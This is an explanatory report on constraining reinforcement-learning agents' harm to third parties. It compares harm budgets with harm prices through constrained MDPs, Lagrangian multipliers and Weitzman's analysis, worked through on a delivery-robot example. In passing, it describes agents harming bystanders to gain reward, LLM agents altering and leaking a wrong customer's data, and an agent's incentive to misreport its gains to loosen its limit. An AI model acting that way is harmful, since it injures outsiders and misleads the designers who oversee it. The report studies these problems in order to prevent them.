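# Harm Budgets and Harm Prices: Limiting an AI Agent's Damage to Third Parties

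## Harm to outsiders as a cost the agent does not bear

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to behave in ways that earn more reward. The reward usually measures progress on a task someone wants done and leaves out how the agent's actions affect everyone else. A designer who wants to protect those other people can set a harm budget, which limits the total harm the agent may do, or a harm price, which subtracts a charge from the reward for each unit of harm. Economists have long compared limits with charges as ways to control pollution, and much of their reasoning also applies to agents.

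The operator is whoever receives the return from the agent's task. The designer sets the budget or the price, which is the regulator's role in the economic models. Outsiders are people or other beings, other than the operator and the user, whom the agent's actions affect.

### Why the agent takes the risk

Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded only for the number of parcels it delivers per hour. It can go around a crowded square or straight through it. Going through saves a few minutes, but the robot occasionally knocks someone down. Training in effect compares the rewards from the two routes, and injuries to pedestrians don't affect either reward. The robot therefore learns to take the shortcut, and it would do so even if the injuries were ten times worse or the shortcut saved only a few seconds. Economists use the term "externality" for a loss like this, which falls on people who had no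 part in the decision and receive nothing for it.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described the same mechanism with a robot that knocks over a vase in its path while moving a box across a room. They pointed out that an objective that covers only one aspect of the world can amount to indifference about all the others. They raised the idea of a limited "budget" of impact. They also noted that side effects are only a stand-in for the real concern, which is externalities, since nobody needs protection from a side effect that everyone likes.

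The amount an agent gains by doing harm varies widely. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained simulated robots to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes among hazards and fragile objects. They trained one version of a standard algorithm on the task reward alone, and a second version with an added, adjustable penalty for unsafe contacts. Averaged over 18 environments, the second version did about 3% as much harm in excess of the limit as the first, and got about 24% of its return. Some of that lost return may reflect weak training methods, since a better algorithm might have found routes both safe and quick, but the harm was plainly useful to the task in these environments.

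In a case at the other extreme, the operator could avoid harming an outsider while giving up almost nothing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested language-model agents on customer records in a retail benchmark, set up so that two customers matched the same search. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account and leaked the data in it. The injured customer is an outsider in the strict sense, but the harm happened because the lookup hid the second match. A version that checked the user's street on the server kept task completion near the level for a single customer.

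An agent can also repeat a harm faster than a person would. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase "externality of action" for losses that an agent's acts impose on parties outside the delegation. In its example, a purchasing agent misreads one page and places all forty orders that the page influences before anyone looks, whereas a clerk with the same misreading places one bad order. The same work raises the problem of attribution, because nobody can make an actor bear a loss without first tracing the loss to that actor. A budget needs this tracing as much as a price does, because both depend on a measurement of the agent's harm.

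### The harm signal and the constrained problem

An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly with some randomness, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. To these standard notions the designer adds a harm signal, a second number, separate from the reward, that records the harm measured at each step. (The technical literature calls it the cost, an awkward word here, because the operator has costs too.) Write r for the reward at a step, c for the harm signal and b for the budget. The agent's problem is then to choose the policy that will

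maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ b,

where T is the number of steps and E denotes the average over episodes. This is a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the present situation contains everything from the past that bears on what happens next. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form and calls a policy feasible if its expected total harm stays within the threshold. Other versions run for ever and discount later steps.

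The standard reference is a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as a study of one controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Outsiders had no special place in it, but the mathematics works for any second quantity that someone wants to limit, such as harm. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from the same formulation, which researchers typically solve by attaching an adjustable weight to the harm. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that the limit applies to an average, so single episodes can exceed it.

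One reason to keep harm out of the reward is that a large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the test environments that Ray and colleagues used, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving becomes worthwhile. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine to whatever level makes the car meet it, so that the designer limits the harm directly instead of setting a price and accepting whatever harm follows.

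Somebody still has to write the harm signal, so a constraint may only move the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from one function to another. Ray and colleagues consider this fair objection to the whole approach. They reply that people can teach a harm signal by example, as they can a reward, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. That seems right, but neither a budget nor a price limits a harm that the signal misses altogether.

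### Pigou's charge and the alternative of a cap

The economic remedy goes back to Arthur Pigou, who in *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920) considered a person A who provides a paid service to B and incidentally harms others, who cannot enforce compensation. His examples include a landowner whose game preserve sends rabbits over a neighbour's fields and a factory that spoils a residential quarter. A better contract between A and B would not help, because the injured people are not parties to it, but the state can tax the activity. Later economists refined this idea into the Pigouvian tax, which charges for each unit of harm an amount equal to marginal damage. Marginal damage is the extra loss to outsiders from one more unit, measured here at the level of harm that is best for society as a whole.

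Pigou proposed a cap as well as taxes. In the same chapter, he argued that where the effects of many people's actions interlock, as in a growing town, an authority should have the power to limit how much building may go on a given area.

The tax has recently come up again, this time as a tax on AI companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that AI shifts costs onto people who do not share its gains, and that a tax can both discourage the harm and raise money for those who suffer it. A price on harm in an agent's training can discourage the harm but raises no money for them, because it is only a number subtracted from the agent's objective.

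If the designer knows everything, the choice between charge and cap makes no difference. Let h be the level of harm, V(h) the return the operator gets at that level, and D(h) the damage to outsiders. Total welfare is V(h) − D(h). Suppose one more unit of harm would bring the operator 8 and cost outsiders 5. Allowing it adds 3 to the total. Suppose instead it would bring 4 and cost 7; then the agent has already gone too far. The best level, h*, lies where the marginal gain from harm equals marginal damage:

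V′(h*) = D′(h*) = p*.

If the agent must pay p* per unit of harm, it maximises V(h) − p*h, so it keeps doing harm as long as another unit brings in more than p*, and stops at h*. If it instead has a harm budget of h*, it uses the whole budget, because its return is still rising at h*. The shadow price of the budget, which is the extra return per unit of additional budget, is V′(h*), and this equals p*.

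In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which most later comparisons build on, Weitzman calls this a formal identity. To find p*, the designer has to know where the two marginal curves cross, and that point also gives h*. This refutes the common argument that prices require less knowledge.

The identity requires that each further unit of harm bring the operator less than the one before and add at least as much damage as the one before. Weitzman mentions this condition in a footnote, but it can matter a good deal for agents. If a task returns h² for h units of harm, up to a maximum of 10 units, the agent will do all 10 at any charge below 10 per unit and none at any charge above it, so a cap can hold harm at 4 but a charge cannot.

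A shadow price also reflects only the operator's costs. In a simulation in Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), a factory may emit only 30% of the carbon it would emit without a limit, and the shadow price of that budget is 1.20 per ton. Switching a unit of output from dirty to clean energy costs an extra 3 and saves 2.5 tons, so each ton avoided costs 1.20. This calculation leaves out the harm to people who live with the emissions. If each ton causes them damage worth 2, the budget is too loose, but the shadow price alone does not show this.

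### A running example

The following figures are invented, and the arithmetic is this report's own. Think of the delivery robot, with h as its measured harm, and with return and damage in the same unit of money. The operator's return is

V(h) = (10 + s)h − h²/2,

where s is +3 or −3 with equal chance. It stands for how much the risky shortcuts happen to be worth on a given occasion. The agent knows s when it acts and the designer does not. Outsiders' damage is

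D(h) = 4h + h²/4.

When s = 0, the marginal gain from harm is 10 − h and the marginal damage is 4 + h/2. They are equal when 6 = 3h/2, so the best level of harm is h = 4 and the price is 10 − 4 = 6.

| Harm h | Operator's return | Damage to outsiders | Total welfare | Marginal gain | Marginal damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
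| 6 | 42 | 33 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 48 | 48 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 65 | −15 | 0 | 9 |

Without a price or a budget, the agent goes to h = 10, the point where more harm brings no further benefit. The operator gains 50 and outsiders lose 65, so everyone together would be better off if the robot had not been used. The last two units of harm add only 2 to the operator's gain but 17 to outsiders' losses. A price of 6 or a budget of 4 brings the agent back to h = 4. Under a real tax, the operator would also pay 24, which is more than the damage of 20 because every unit is charged at the damage done by the last one. If the price exists only in training, the operator keeps the full 32 and outsiders bear the full 20, as they would under the budget.

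Now let s vary. If s is +3, the best level of harm is 6 and the right price is 7. If s is −3, the best level is 2 and the right price is 5. A designer who must fix one budget or one price in advance cannot get both cases right. An instruction that depended on s would solve the problem, but Weitzman observes that such instructions are difficult to write, and that often only the producer knows the facts they depend on. The designer cannot rely on asking the agent for s either, because an agent that earns more under a looser limit has an incentive to report +3 whatever the true value is.

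The damage curve is uncertain too, even for harms that people have measured for decades. *The Accident Externality from Driving* (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, 2006) estimates that a typical additional driver in California, by making traffic denser, raises other drivers' insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year, depending on the statistical model. That range includes only insurance costs. Few designers of AI agents will have data nearly as good, so they have to choose a budget or a price before learning s or the true damage, and the two instruments go wrong in different ways.

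### Total welfare or the least damage

"Better" can mean two things here. Weitzman looks for the greatest total welfare, benefits minus costs, so a unit of gain to the operator offsets a unit of loss to an outsider. In the example (with s at 0), going from h = 3 to h = 4 brings the operator 6.5 and costs outsiders 5.75, so it counts as an improvement. The outsiders could reasonably disagree, since they never consented to the trade and receive none of the 6.5. For them, better means less damage. Minimizing damage alone would mean switching the robot off, but comparing damage is a sensible way to choose between two instruments that both let the robot work.

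The two aims can conflict even when the designer knows s. Suppose harm is always at the level that maximizes welfare, which is 6 when s is +3 and 2 when s is −3. Average welfare is then 15, compared with 12 if harm stays at 4. Average harm is 4 either way, but average damage rises from 20 to 21 because raising harm to 6 adds more damage than lowering it to 2 removes. Letting harm vary therefore benefits the operator but leaves outsiders slightly worse off.

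Engineers often follow neither aim exactly. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks its limit below every agent that keeps it, regardless of returns, because they think safety requirements usually have a point beyond which reducing harm further doesn't make the system usefully safer. The running example has no such point, because every unit of harm below 4 still costs somebody at least 4.

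## How a limit on harm becomes a price during training

Designers usually enforce a harm budget by having the training algorithm penalize the agent for harm and adjust the penalty until average harm is within the limit. This adjustable penalty is the harm price. It is called the multiplier, written λ, and the technique is called Lagrangian, after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange.

### One training cycle

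Write J(π) for the average return of a policy π and H(π) for its average total harm per episode. The Lagrangian combines them with the budget b:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(H(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

Training searches for the policy that maximizes L and the multiplier λ that minimizes it. If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy leaves part of the budget unused, L is smallest at λ = 0, so the charge disappears. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) traces the step-by-step procedure for this search to a 1958 work by the economist Hirofumi Uzawa and others.

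In each cycle, the algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records the reward and the harm signal at every step. It averages the total harm over the batch and changes the multiplier by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(H − b)),

where η is a step size that the designer chooses. It then trains the policy for a while on r − λc, the reward minus λ times the harm signal, and starts again. The term λb drops out because no action affects it.

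SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for this kind of training, shows a typical set-up, with a limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. The code also divides the combined signal by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier does not cause oversized changes to the policy. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another library, a large starting multiplier or step size can reduce the agent's reward, and a small one can let the agent break the limit.

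Suppose the delivery robot has s = 0, a budget of 4 and a step size of 0.5, and retrains fully in each cycle, so that its harm settles at h = 10 − λ. With no charge, harm is 10, which exceeds the budget by 6, so λ rises to 3. Harm then falls to 7, and λ rises to 4.5. Harm falls to 5.5, then to 4.75, and its excess over the budget halves each cycle until λ settles at 6 and harm at 4.

Under this rule, the multiplier equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses over the budget, as long as it stays above zero. To climb from 0 to 6 at a step size of 0.5, it needs a net excess of 12 units of harm, here 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on. A smaller step size would require more. In a simulator this harms nobody, but if the agent trained on a real street, pedestrians would bear the 12 units before the charge reached the right level.

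### The multiplier as a shadow price

Let W(b) be the highest average return any policy can achieve within the budget b. At the optimum, the multiplier λ* equals the slope of W at b, which is the budget's shadow price.

Let G(λ) be the most the agent can earn, net of charges, when it pays λ per unit of harm: the maximum of J(π) − λH(π) over all policies. A policy that keeps to the budget earns at most G(λ) + λb, since its harm is at most b. Therefore W(b) ≤ G(λ) + λb for every λ. Suppose that at λ* the two sides are equal. Then for any other budget b′,

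W(b′) ≤ G(λ*) + λ*b′ = W(b) + λ*(b′ − b).

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ* that touches the curve W at b and never passes below it. If the curve is smooth at b, only its tangent can do that, so

W′(b) = λ*.

If the curve has a corner at b, several slopes fit and the multiplier may be any of them.

The assumption that the two sides meet is hard to justify, because changing a policy's parameters can affect return and harm in irregular ways. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved it for bounded rewards, provided that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. The proof uses the fact that for any two policies, another policy has exactly the average of their returns and the average of their harms, so W never bends upwards. For policies that a neural network represents only approximately, the paper shows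 that the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to the approximation error. Even with no gap, a penalty fixed at λ* may fail to reproduce the budget, because policies with different amounts of harm can score equally well under that penalty.

The same reasoning explains why the update rule uses only measured harm and ignores how the policy will change in response to the new multiplier. At a maximum, small changes in policy have no first-order effect on L, so the slope of the maximised Lagrangian with respect to λ is b − H. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) cites this result, Danskin's theorem, to justify treating the policy as constant in the multiplier step. If the step size never shrinks, as in the paper's experiments, the multiplier ends up near its best value but doesn't quite reach it.

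### What the multiplier measures

Like any shadow price, λ* measures only the operator's marginal gain from harm at the budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". That is accurate for the agent, but readers could mistake the price for an estimate of how much the violation harms other people.

In the running example, W(b) equals V(b) as long as the budget binds, so λ* = 10 + s − b. Suppose s stays the same throughout a training run, as it might if the robot trains for one particular square.

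| s | Budget | Multiplier | Harm | Damage to outsiders | Marginal damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| +3 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| −3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| +3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 33 | 7 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 65 | 9 |

With a budget of 4, the multiplier is 3 in one square and 9 in another, although pedestrians suffer damage of 20 in both and one more unit of harm would cost them 6 in both. The multiplier equals marginal damage only where the budget was right to begin with, which is at 4 for s = 0, at 2 for s = −3 and at 6 for s = +3. The last row should worry a designer most. A budget of 12 is so loose that the robot never uses all of it, the multiplier is 0, and the next unit of harm would still cost outsiders 9. (A multiplier can also drop to zero because training never happened to sample a disaster.)

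The multiplier also depends on the units of reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, consider two tasks that are identical except that one multiplies every reward by a constant. The best policy is the same in both, but the best multiplier is also multiplied by that constant. If the operator's earnings from every route doubled, the robot's multiplier would double too, even though the harm to pedestrians would not change.

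The multiplier is still useful to a designer with an independent estimate of marginal damage. If marginal damage is 6, a multiplier that settles at 9 means the budget is tighter than total welfare warrants, and one that settles at 3 means it is too loose. The designer could not learn s by asking, but can calculate it from the multiplier, because at a budget of 4, s equals the multiplier minus 6.

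### A factory with a carbon budget

Rawat's carbon simulation, mentioned earlier for its shadow price of 1.20 per ton, allows a learned multiplier to be compared with the exact answer. A factory holds up to 8 units of stock and faces demand that switches randomly between a low and a high regime. Each day it makes up to 3 units, which sell for 10 each. Making a unit with dirty energy costs 2 and emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide, while making one with clean energy costs 5 and emits half a ton. Unsold stock costs 1 per unit. The simulation gives slightly less weight to profit and emissions on later days, and the budget is 31.35 tons of discounted emissions.

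The problem is small enough to solve exactly by linear programming. Rawat also trained two versions of Q-learning, ten times each from different random starts. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation.

| Method | Return | Emissions | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution within the budget | 186.4 | 31.35 | 1.20 |
| Q-learning without a budget | 257.8 | 99.08 | none |
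| Q-learning with a multiplier | 178.4 | 28.44 | 1.40 |

The multiplier started at zero, climbed to 1.40 with almost no overshoot, and stayed there. The trained agent kept to the budget on average, and its return was about 4% below the exact optimum, though part of that gap comes from cutting the test runs off after 100 days. The exact policy chooses at random between dirty and clean energy in one situation, whereas Q-learning finds a policy that always makes the same choice there. The final multiplier was a sixth higher than the true shadow price. Anyone who uses a trained multiplier to estimate how much return is lost by avoiding harm should expect errors of this size even in a toy problem.

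The multiplier is also a poor guide to total harm. The best unconstrained policy earns 273 and emits about 104.5 tons, so the budget lowers return by 86.6 and emissions by about 73 tons. The average loss of 1.18 per ton is close to the shadow price of 1.20 for the last ton, which implies that the slope of W barely changes over most of the range. A budget of 60 tons would have nearly the same shadow price as the budget of 31.35 tons, with almost twice the emissions.

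### Lag, overshoot and PID control

The factory's multiplier behaved unusually well. In practice, an algorithm only partly retrains the policy in each cycle, so harm responds slowly while the multiplier keeps adding up excesses. Stooke and colleagues saw harm oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most of the simulated robot environments they tried. Researchers had noticed the problem in related methods as early as 1988. Stooke and colleagues contributed a diagnosis from control engineering. The standard rule is integral control, which responds only to the accumulated error and therefore tends to act late.

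Their remedy borrows the PID controller, a standard device in industrial machinery. The multiplier becomes a weighted sum of the current excess (the proportional term), the accumulated excess (the integral term) and the latest increase in harm (the derivative term). The proportional term makes the multiplier jump as soon as harm is over the limit and drop as soon as it is under. The derivative term raises the multiplier while harm is still climbing towards the limit. The integral term has to stay in the formula, because without it a steady violation could persist.

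To compare the two rules, suppose the robot's harm changes each cycle by only a fifth of the gap between the marginal gain and the charge. The plain rule has a step size of 0.5, and the other rule adds a proportional term equal to twice the current excess.

| Cycle | Harm, plain rule | Multiplier, plain rule | Harm, with proportional term | Multiplier, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
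| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 19 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Under the plain rule, the multiplier is 10.6 when harm first drops below 4, although a multiplier of 6 would hold harm at 4. The robot then becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls, and harm exceeds the budget again around cycle 16. The excesses add up to 21 units before harm first comes within the budget, compared with 12 with the proportional term. A larger step size, an alternative to the proportional term, made the multiplier swing between extremes in experiments by Stooke and colleagues, and returns fell.

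The benefit of PID control is disputed. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared multiplier rules on two robot tasks with four underlying algorithms. PID control reduced the share of training spent over the limit in seven of the eight comparisons, but often only modestly, as in one case where it fell from 81% to 72%. Their own rule, which estimates disturbances and tightens the limit gradually from the current level of harm, did better in all eight, though its violation rates still ranged from 29% to 71%. By design, it also allows some harm above the limit early in training, which is much more reasonable in a simulator than on a street.

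Other recent work is less favorable to PID control. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, write that it often does no better than the plain rule in practice. They instead add a penalty on the squared violation, which acts at once while the multiplier catches up. *CSPO* (2026) notes that PID control has extra settings to tune. In tests with several limits at once, *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of those settings kept the agent steadily near its limits.

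The method in the 2020 paper by Stooke and colleagues is now mostly a baseline for newer rules, but the basic cycle they set out to improve is still the one in use. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant among approaches that learn without a model of the environment. Rawat's survey describes PPO-Lagrangian the same way. PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to a common algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

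### Budgets the agent cannot meet

The multiplier settles only if some policy keeps within the budget. Suppose the robot's streets are so crowded that every way of driving causes harm of at least 2, and the designer sets a budget of 1. Every cycle then exceeds the budget by at least 1, so λ rises by at least 0.5 every cycle without end. Correspondingly, Paternain and colleagues note that the multiplier is infinite when no policy can satisfy the constraints.

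With the usual division by 1 + λ, the reward's weight in training shrinks towards zero as the multiplier λ grows. At λ = 99 the weight is 1%, and the robot learns almost nothing except how to avoid people. Outsiders may not object, but the operator gets a nearly useless robot that still breaks its limit. If the streets later empty and the robot can meet its budget, λ takes a long time to fall. After 100 cycles with an excess of 1, λ has risen by 50, and it needs another 100 cycles with a slack of 1 to fall back.

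A budget that is hard to meet can look like an impossible one for a while. Roy and colleagues, who trained characters for video games, warn that when an agent takes long to discover the required behaviour, the multiplier can grow very large and destabilise learning. They rescale the weights on the task and on all the limits so that they always sum to one. This limits the size of the updates, but it can't make an impossible budget possible. A ceiling on λ has a similar weakness, because once the multiplier reaches the ceiling, the agent faces a fixed penalty per unit of harm and nothing holds harm to the budget any more.

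If a large enough multiplier does reduce harm, it stops growing by itself. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) proves a version of this for its own method, in which the multiplier cannot rise further above a certain level once the policy satisfies the constraint. If the multiplier rises but harm does not fall, the budget may therefore be unachievable, and the designer has to choose between loosening it and not deploying the agent.

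### Freezing the multiplier or the policy

An adaptive multiplier is a quantity instrument, because the designer fixes the amount of harm and the rate λ adjusts to whatever value enforces it. The market price of emission permits adjusts in the same way under a fixed cap. Under a tax, the rate stays fixed and the amount of harm changes with circumstances. The multiplier still affects the agent just as a tax would, since every unit of harm reduces its objective by λ.

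The multiplier λ becomes a price instrument when the designer freezes it while the agent keeps learning. Suppose training settles at λ = 6 with s = 0, and then s rises to +3, perhaps because the operator starts paying more for fast deliveries. With an adaptive multiplier, harm jumps to 7 and then falls back to 4 as λ climbs to 9. With λ frozen at 6, harm stays at 7, and damage doubles from 20 to about 40. If s drops to −3 instead, the frozen multiplier cuts harm to 1 and damage to about 4, whereas with an adaptive multiplier, λ falls to 3 and harm returns to 4. Further learning can undermine a frozen multiplier even if nothing outside the agent changes, because an improvement in the agent's ability to profit from risky shortcuts has the same effect as a rise in s.

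A small error in the frozen value can matter too. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mapped return against harm on eight tasks and found the results highly sensitive to λ. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CLAUSE*, tested a constant multiplier in a system whose agents gather evidence for a language model under limits on time, text and graph edits. These limits protect the operator's resources rather than third parties, but the mechanism is the same. The system answered fewer questions correctly with constant multipliers than with adaptive ones, while using 15% more graph edges and taking 6% longer.

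The multiplier λ affects the agent's behaviour only through training. If the algorithm keeps updating λ after the policy is frozen, λ rises when harm is over the budget and falls when harm is under it, but the agent's behaviour stays the same. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that the multiplier's exact best response to a fixed policy is all or nothing. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so its minimum is at zero if harm is under the budget and at the highest permitted value if harm is over it. The intermediate value that equals the shadow price emerges only when the policy can respond to λ.

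Some systems avoid this by making the charge an input to the agent's decisions. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agents use the multiplier to choose each action, so the researchers could vary it on one trained model and trace the whole trade-off between the task and the constraint without retraining. Zhao and colleagues built a system that can run under either caps or fixed prices from a single trained version, so an operator can still choose between them after training.

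An ordinary frozen policy doesn't allow this choice. The robot that learned to keep harm at 4 will continue driving the way it was trained to. If twice as many people start crossing the square, its harm may well double, whether it was trained with a harm budget or a harm price.

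## Budget or price when the agent's gain from harm is uncertain

A price of 6 and a budget of 4 lead the delivery robot to the same harm only when s, the extra value of its shortcuts, is 0. At other values of s, the budget still fixes harm, while the price lets it rise and fall with s. This variation can raise or lower total welfare, and Weitzman derived the condition that determines which. Rearranging his formula also shows how the operator and outsiders each fare.

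### Weitzman's formula

Weitzman's planner regulates a good, such as clean air, that costs producers something and benefits everyone else. For an agent, the cost is the return the operator gives up when the agent avoids harm, and the benefit is the damage outsiders escape. In terms of harm, the model is

V(h) = (a + s)h − ch²/2 and D(h) = (d + u)h + eh²/2.

The marginal gain from harm starts at a + s and falls by c with each unit of harm. The letter c no longer stands for the harm signal. Marginal damage starts at d + u and rises by e with each unit. The shifts s and u average zero and vary independently, and the designer knows neither in advance. The variance of s, its average squared value, is σ². In the running example, a = 10, c = 1, d = 4, e = 0.5, u = 0 and σ² = 9.

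Under a budget b, the agent uses the whole budget as long as harm still pays at that level. Since s and u average zero, average welfare is

(a − d)b − (c + e)b²/2.

This is greatest at b = (a − d)/(c + e), which is 4 in the example.

Under a price p, the agent stops where its marginal gain equals the price, at a + s − ch = p. Harm is therefore

h = m + s/c, where m = (a − p)/c.

The price fixes average harm, m, and lets actual harm move with s. This changes average welfare in two ways. Harm is now high when it is most valuable, so the product sh averages σ²/c instead of zero. Harm also varies, so h² averages m² + σ²/c² instead of m². Average welfare becomes

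(a − d)m − (c + e)m²/2 + σ²/c − (c + e)σ²/(2c²).

The first two terms are the same as under a budget, with m in place of b. The best average harm is therefore still 4, and the price that produces it is 6. The last two terms are the advantage of the price over the budget:

Δ = σ²(c − e)/(2c²).

The price does better than the budget if marginal gain falls faster than marginal damage rises, and worse if it falls more slowly. More uncertainty about s increases the difference between them but doesn't change which is better. Weitzman derived the formula as an approximation for small uncertainty, but it is exact when both marginal curves are straight lines, as they are here.

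The slopes matter because neither instrument makes harm respond correctly to s. The best level of harm changes by s/(c + e). Under a price, the agent changes its harm by s/c, which is always too much, because it ignores the rise in marginal damage as harm increases. Under a budget, harm does not change. In the example, harm should change by 2 units when s is 3. The price changes it by 3 and the budget by 0, so the price comes closer.

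The formula assumes that the budget always binds and that the price never drives harm to zero. Karp (2025) makes the same assumption in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation* and warns that it rules out very tight and very lax policies. For instance, a very loose budget does not bind when s is low.

The budget must also hold at each value of s, but Lagrangian training often enforces only an average. Suppose both values of s occur in one training run and the robot can see which applies. A budget of 4 on expected harm then lets the robot do 7 units of harm when s is +3 and 1 unit when s is −3. The multiplier settles at 6, and the robot behaves exactly as it would under a fixed penalty of 6.

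### The same instruments with two damage curves

In the running example, the price does better than the budget by 9 × (1 − 0.5)/2 = 2.25. If the damage curve is instead D(h) = 3h²/4, marginal damage is 3h/2, which is still 6 at h = 4, so the best budget and the best price stay the same. But e rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the budget now does better than the price by 2.25.

| Damage curve | Instrument | Harm | Average return to operator | Average damage | Average welfare |
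|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4h + h²/4 | Budget of 4 | 4 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| 4h + h²/4 | Price of 6 | 1 or 7 | 36.5 | 22.25 | 14.25 |
| 3h²/4 | Budget of 4 | 4 | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| 3h²/4 | Price of 6 | 1 or 7 | 36.5 | 18.75 | 17.75 |

A designer who knew only that marginal damage is 6 at the best level of harm could set either a budget or a price correctly, but wouldn't know which to use. Choosing between them also requires the slope of marginal damage (how much worse the seventh unit of harm is than the fourth), which few designers will have measured.

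When marginal damage is constant (e = 0), Weitzman advises announcing it as the price and letting the producer decide how much to produce. If instead the marginal gain falls very steeply, the agent does almost the same harm at any reasonable price, so the choice between a budget and a price hardly matters.

A price is dangerous when the agent's marginal gain is nearly flat. Suppose the marginal gain is 7 + s − h/4, where s is either +1 or −1, and damage is 4h + h²/4 as before. The best budget is still 4 and the best price still 6. Under the price, however, harm is either 0 or 8, and the result is worse than under the budget by 2. With the original, steeper curve and the same small uncertainty, the price would be better by 0.25. An agent that can repeat a profitable harmful act many times, at nearly the same gain each time, has a nearly flat curve. So does a producer with piecewise-linear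 costs, for whom Weitzman found that a price works very badly on the flat stretches.

In Weitzman's formula, a price is far worse than a quantity if marginal gain is almost flat or marginal damage is very steep, but far better only if both curves are almost flat and marginal damage is the flatter of the two. He concluded that planners unsure of the slopes will often prefer quantities, because quantities are better at avoiding very bad mistakes. His example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering each airline to supply a quota wastes money, since some could supply planes more cheaply than others, but offering a price per flight risks getting too few planes.

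The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 brought a real fall in s, and it shows the drawback of a budget. Emissions fell 6.6% in the United States and 7.2% in the European Union, according to *Prices versus quantities*, an encyclopedia chapter by Hsu, and the price of power-plant emission permits in the north-eastern states dropped 30% between two auctions three months apart. Hsu argues that polluters had no reason to cut further because emissions were already below a cap, whereas a tax would have kept rewarding cuts. He adds that the argument reverses in a boom, when a cap restrains polluters more. Outsiders in the robot example likewise do better under the price when s is −3 and under the budget when s is +3.

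### Why uncertainty about damage drops out

The shift u doesn't appear in the formula, even though a designer is usually much less sure of the damage to outsiders than of the gain to the operator. Adar and Griffin (1976) explain why in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*. A polluter facing a tax considers only its own costs and the tax rate, so it doesn't react if damage turns out to be higher than the regulator expected. It wouldn't react under a limit either. Both instruments then allow the same pollution and cause the same loss.

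Suppose the first unit of harm does either 2 or 6 in damage to outsiders, instead of 4, with equal chance and independently of s. Damage under the budget is 12 in the mild case and 28 in the severe case. Average damage under the price is 14.25 and 30.25, which is 2.25 higher in both cases, so learning which case holds would not help the designer choose between a budget of 4 and a price of 6. It would help a great deal in setting the level of either one, because both allow far too much harm in the severe case.

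This result covers uncertainty about how high the marginal damage curve lies, but not about how steep it is. It requires that u be independent of s and that the designer care only about averages. Adar and Griffin also show that when the shock multiplies the polluter's marginal cost instead of adding to it, the comparison depends on the shape of the whole probability distribution.

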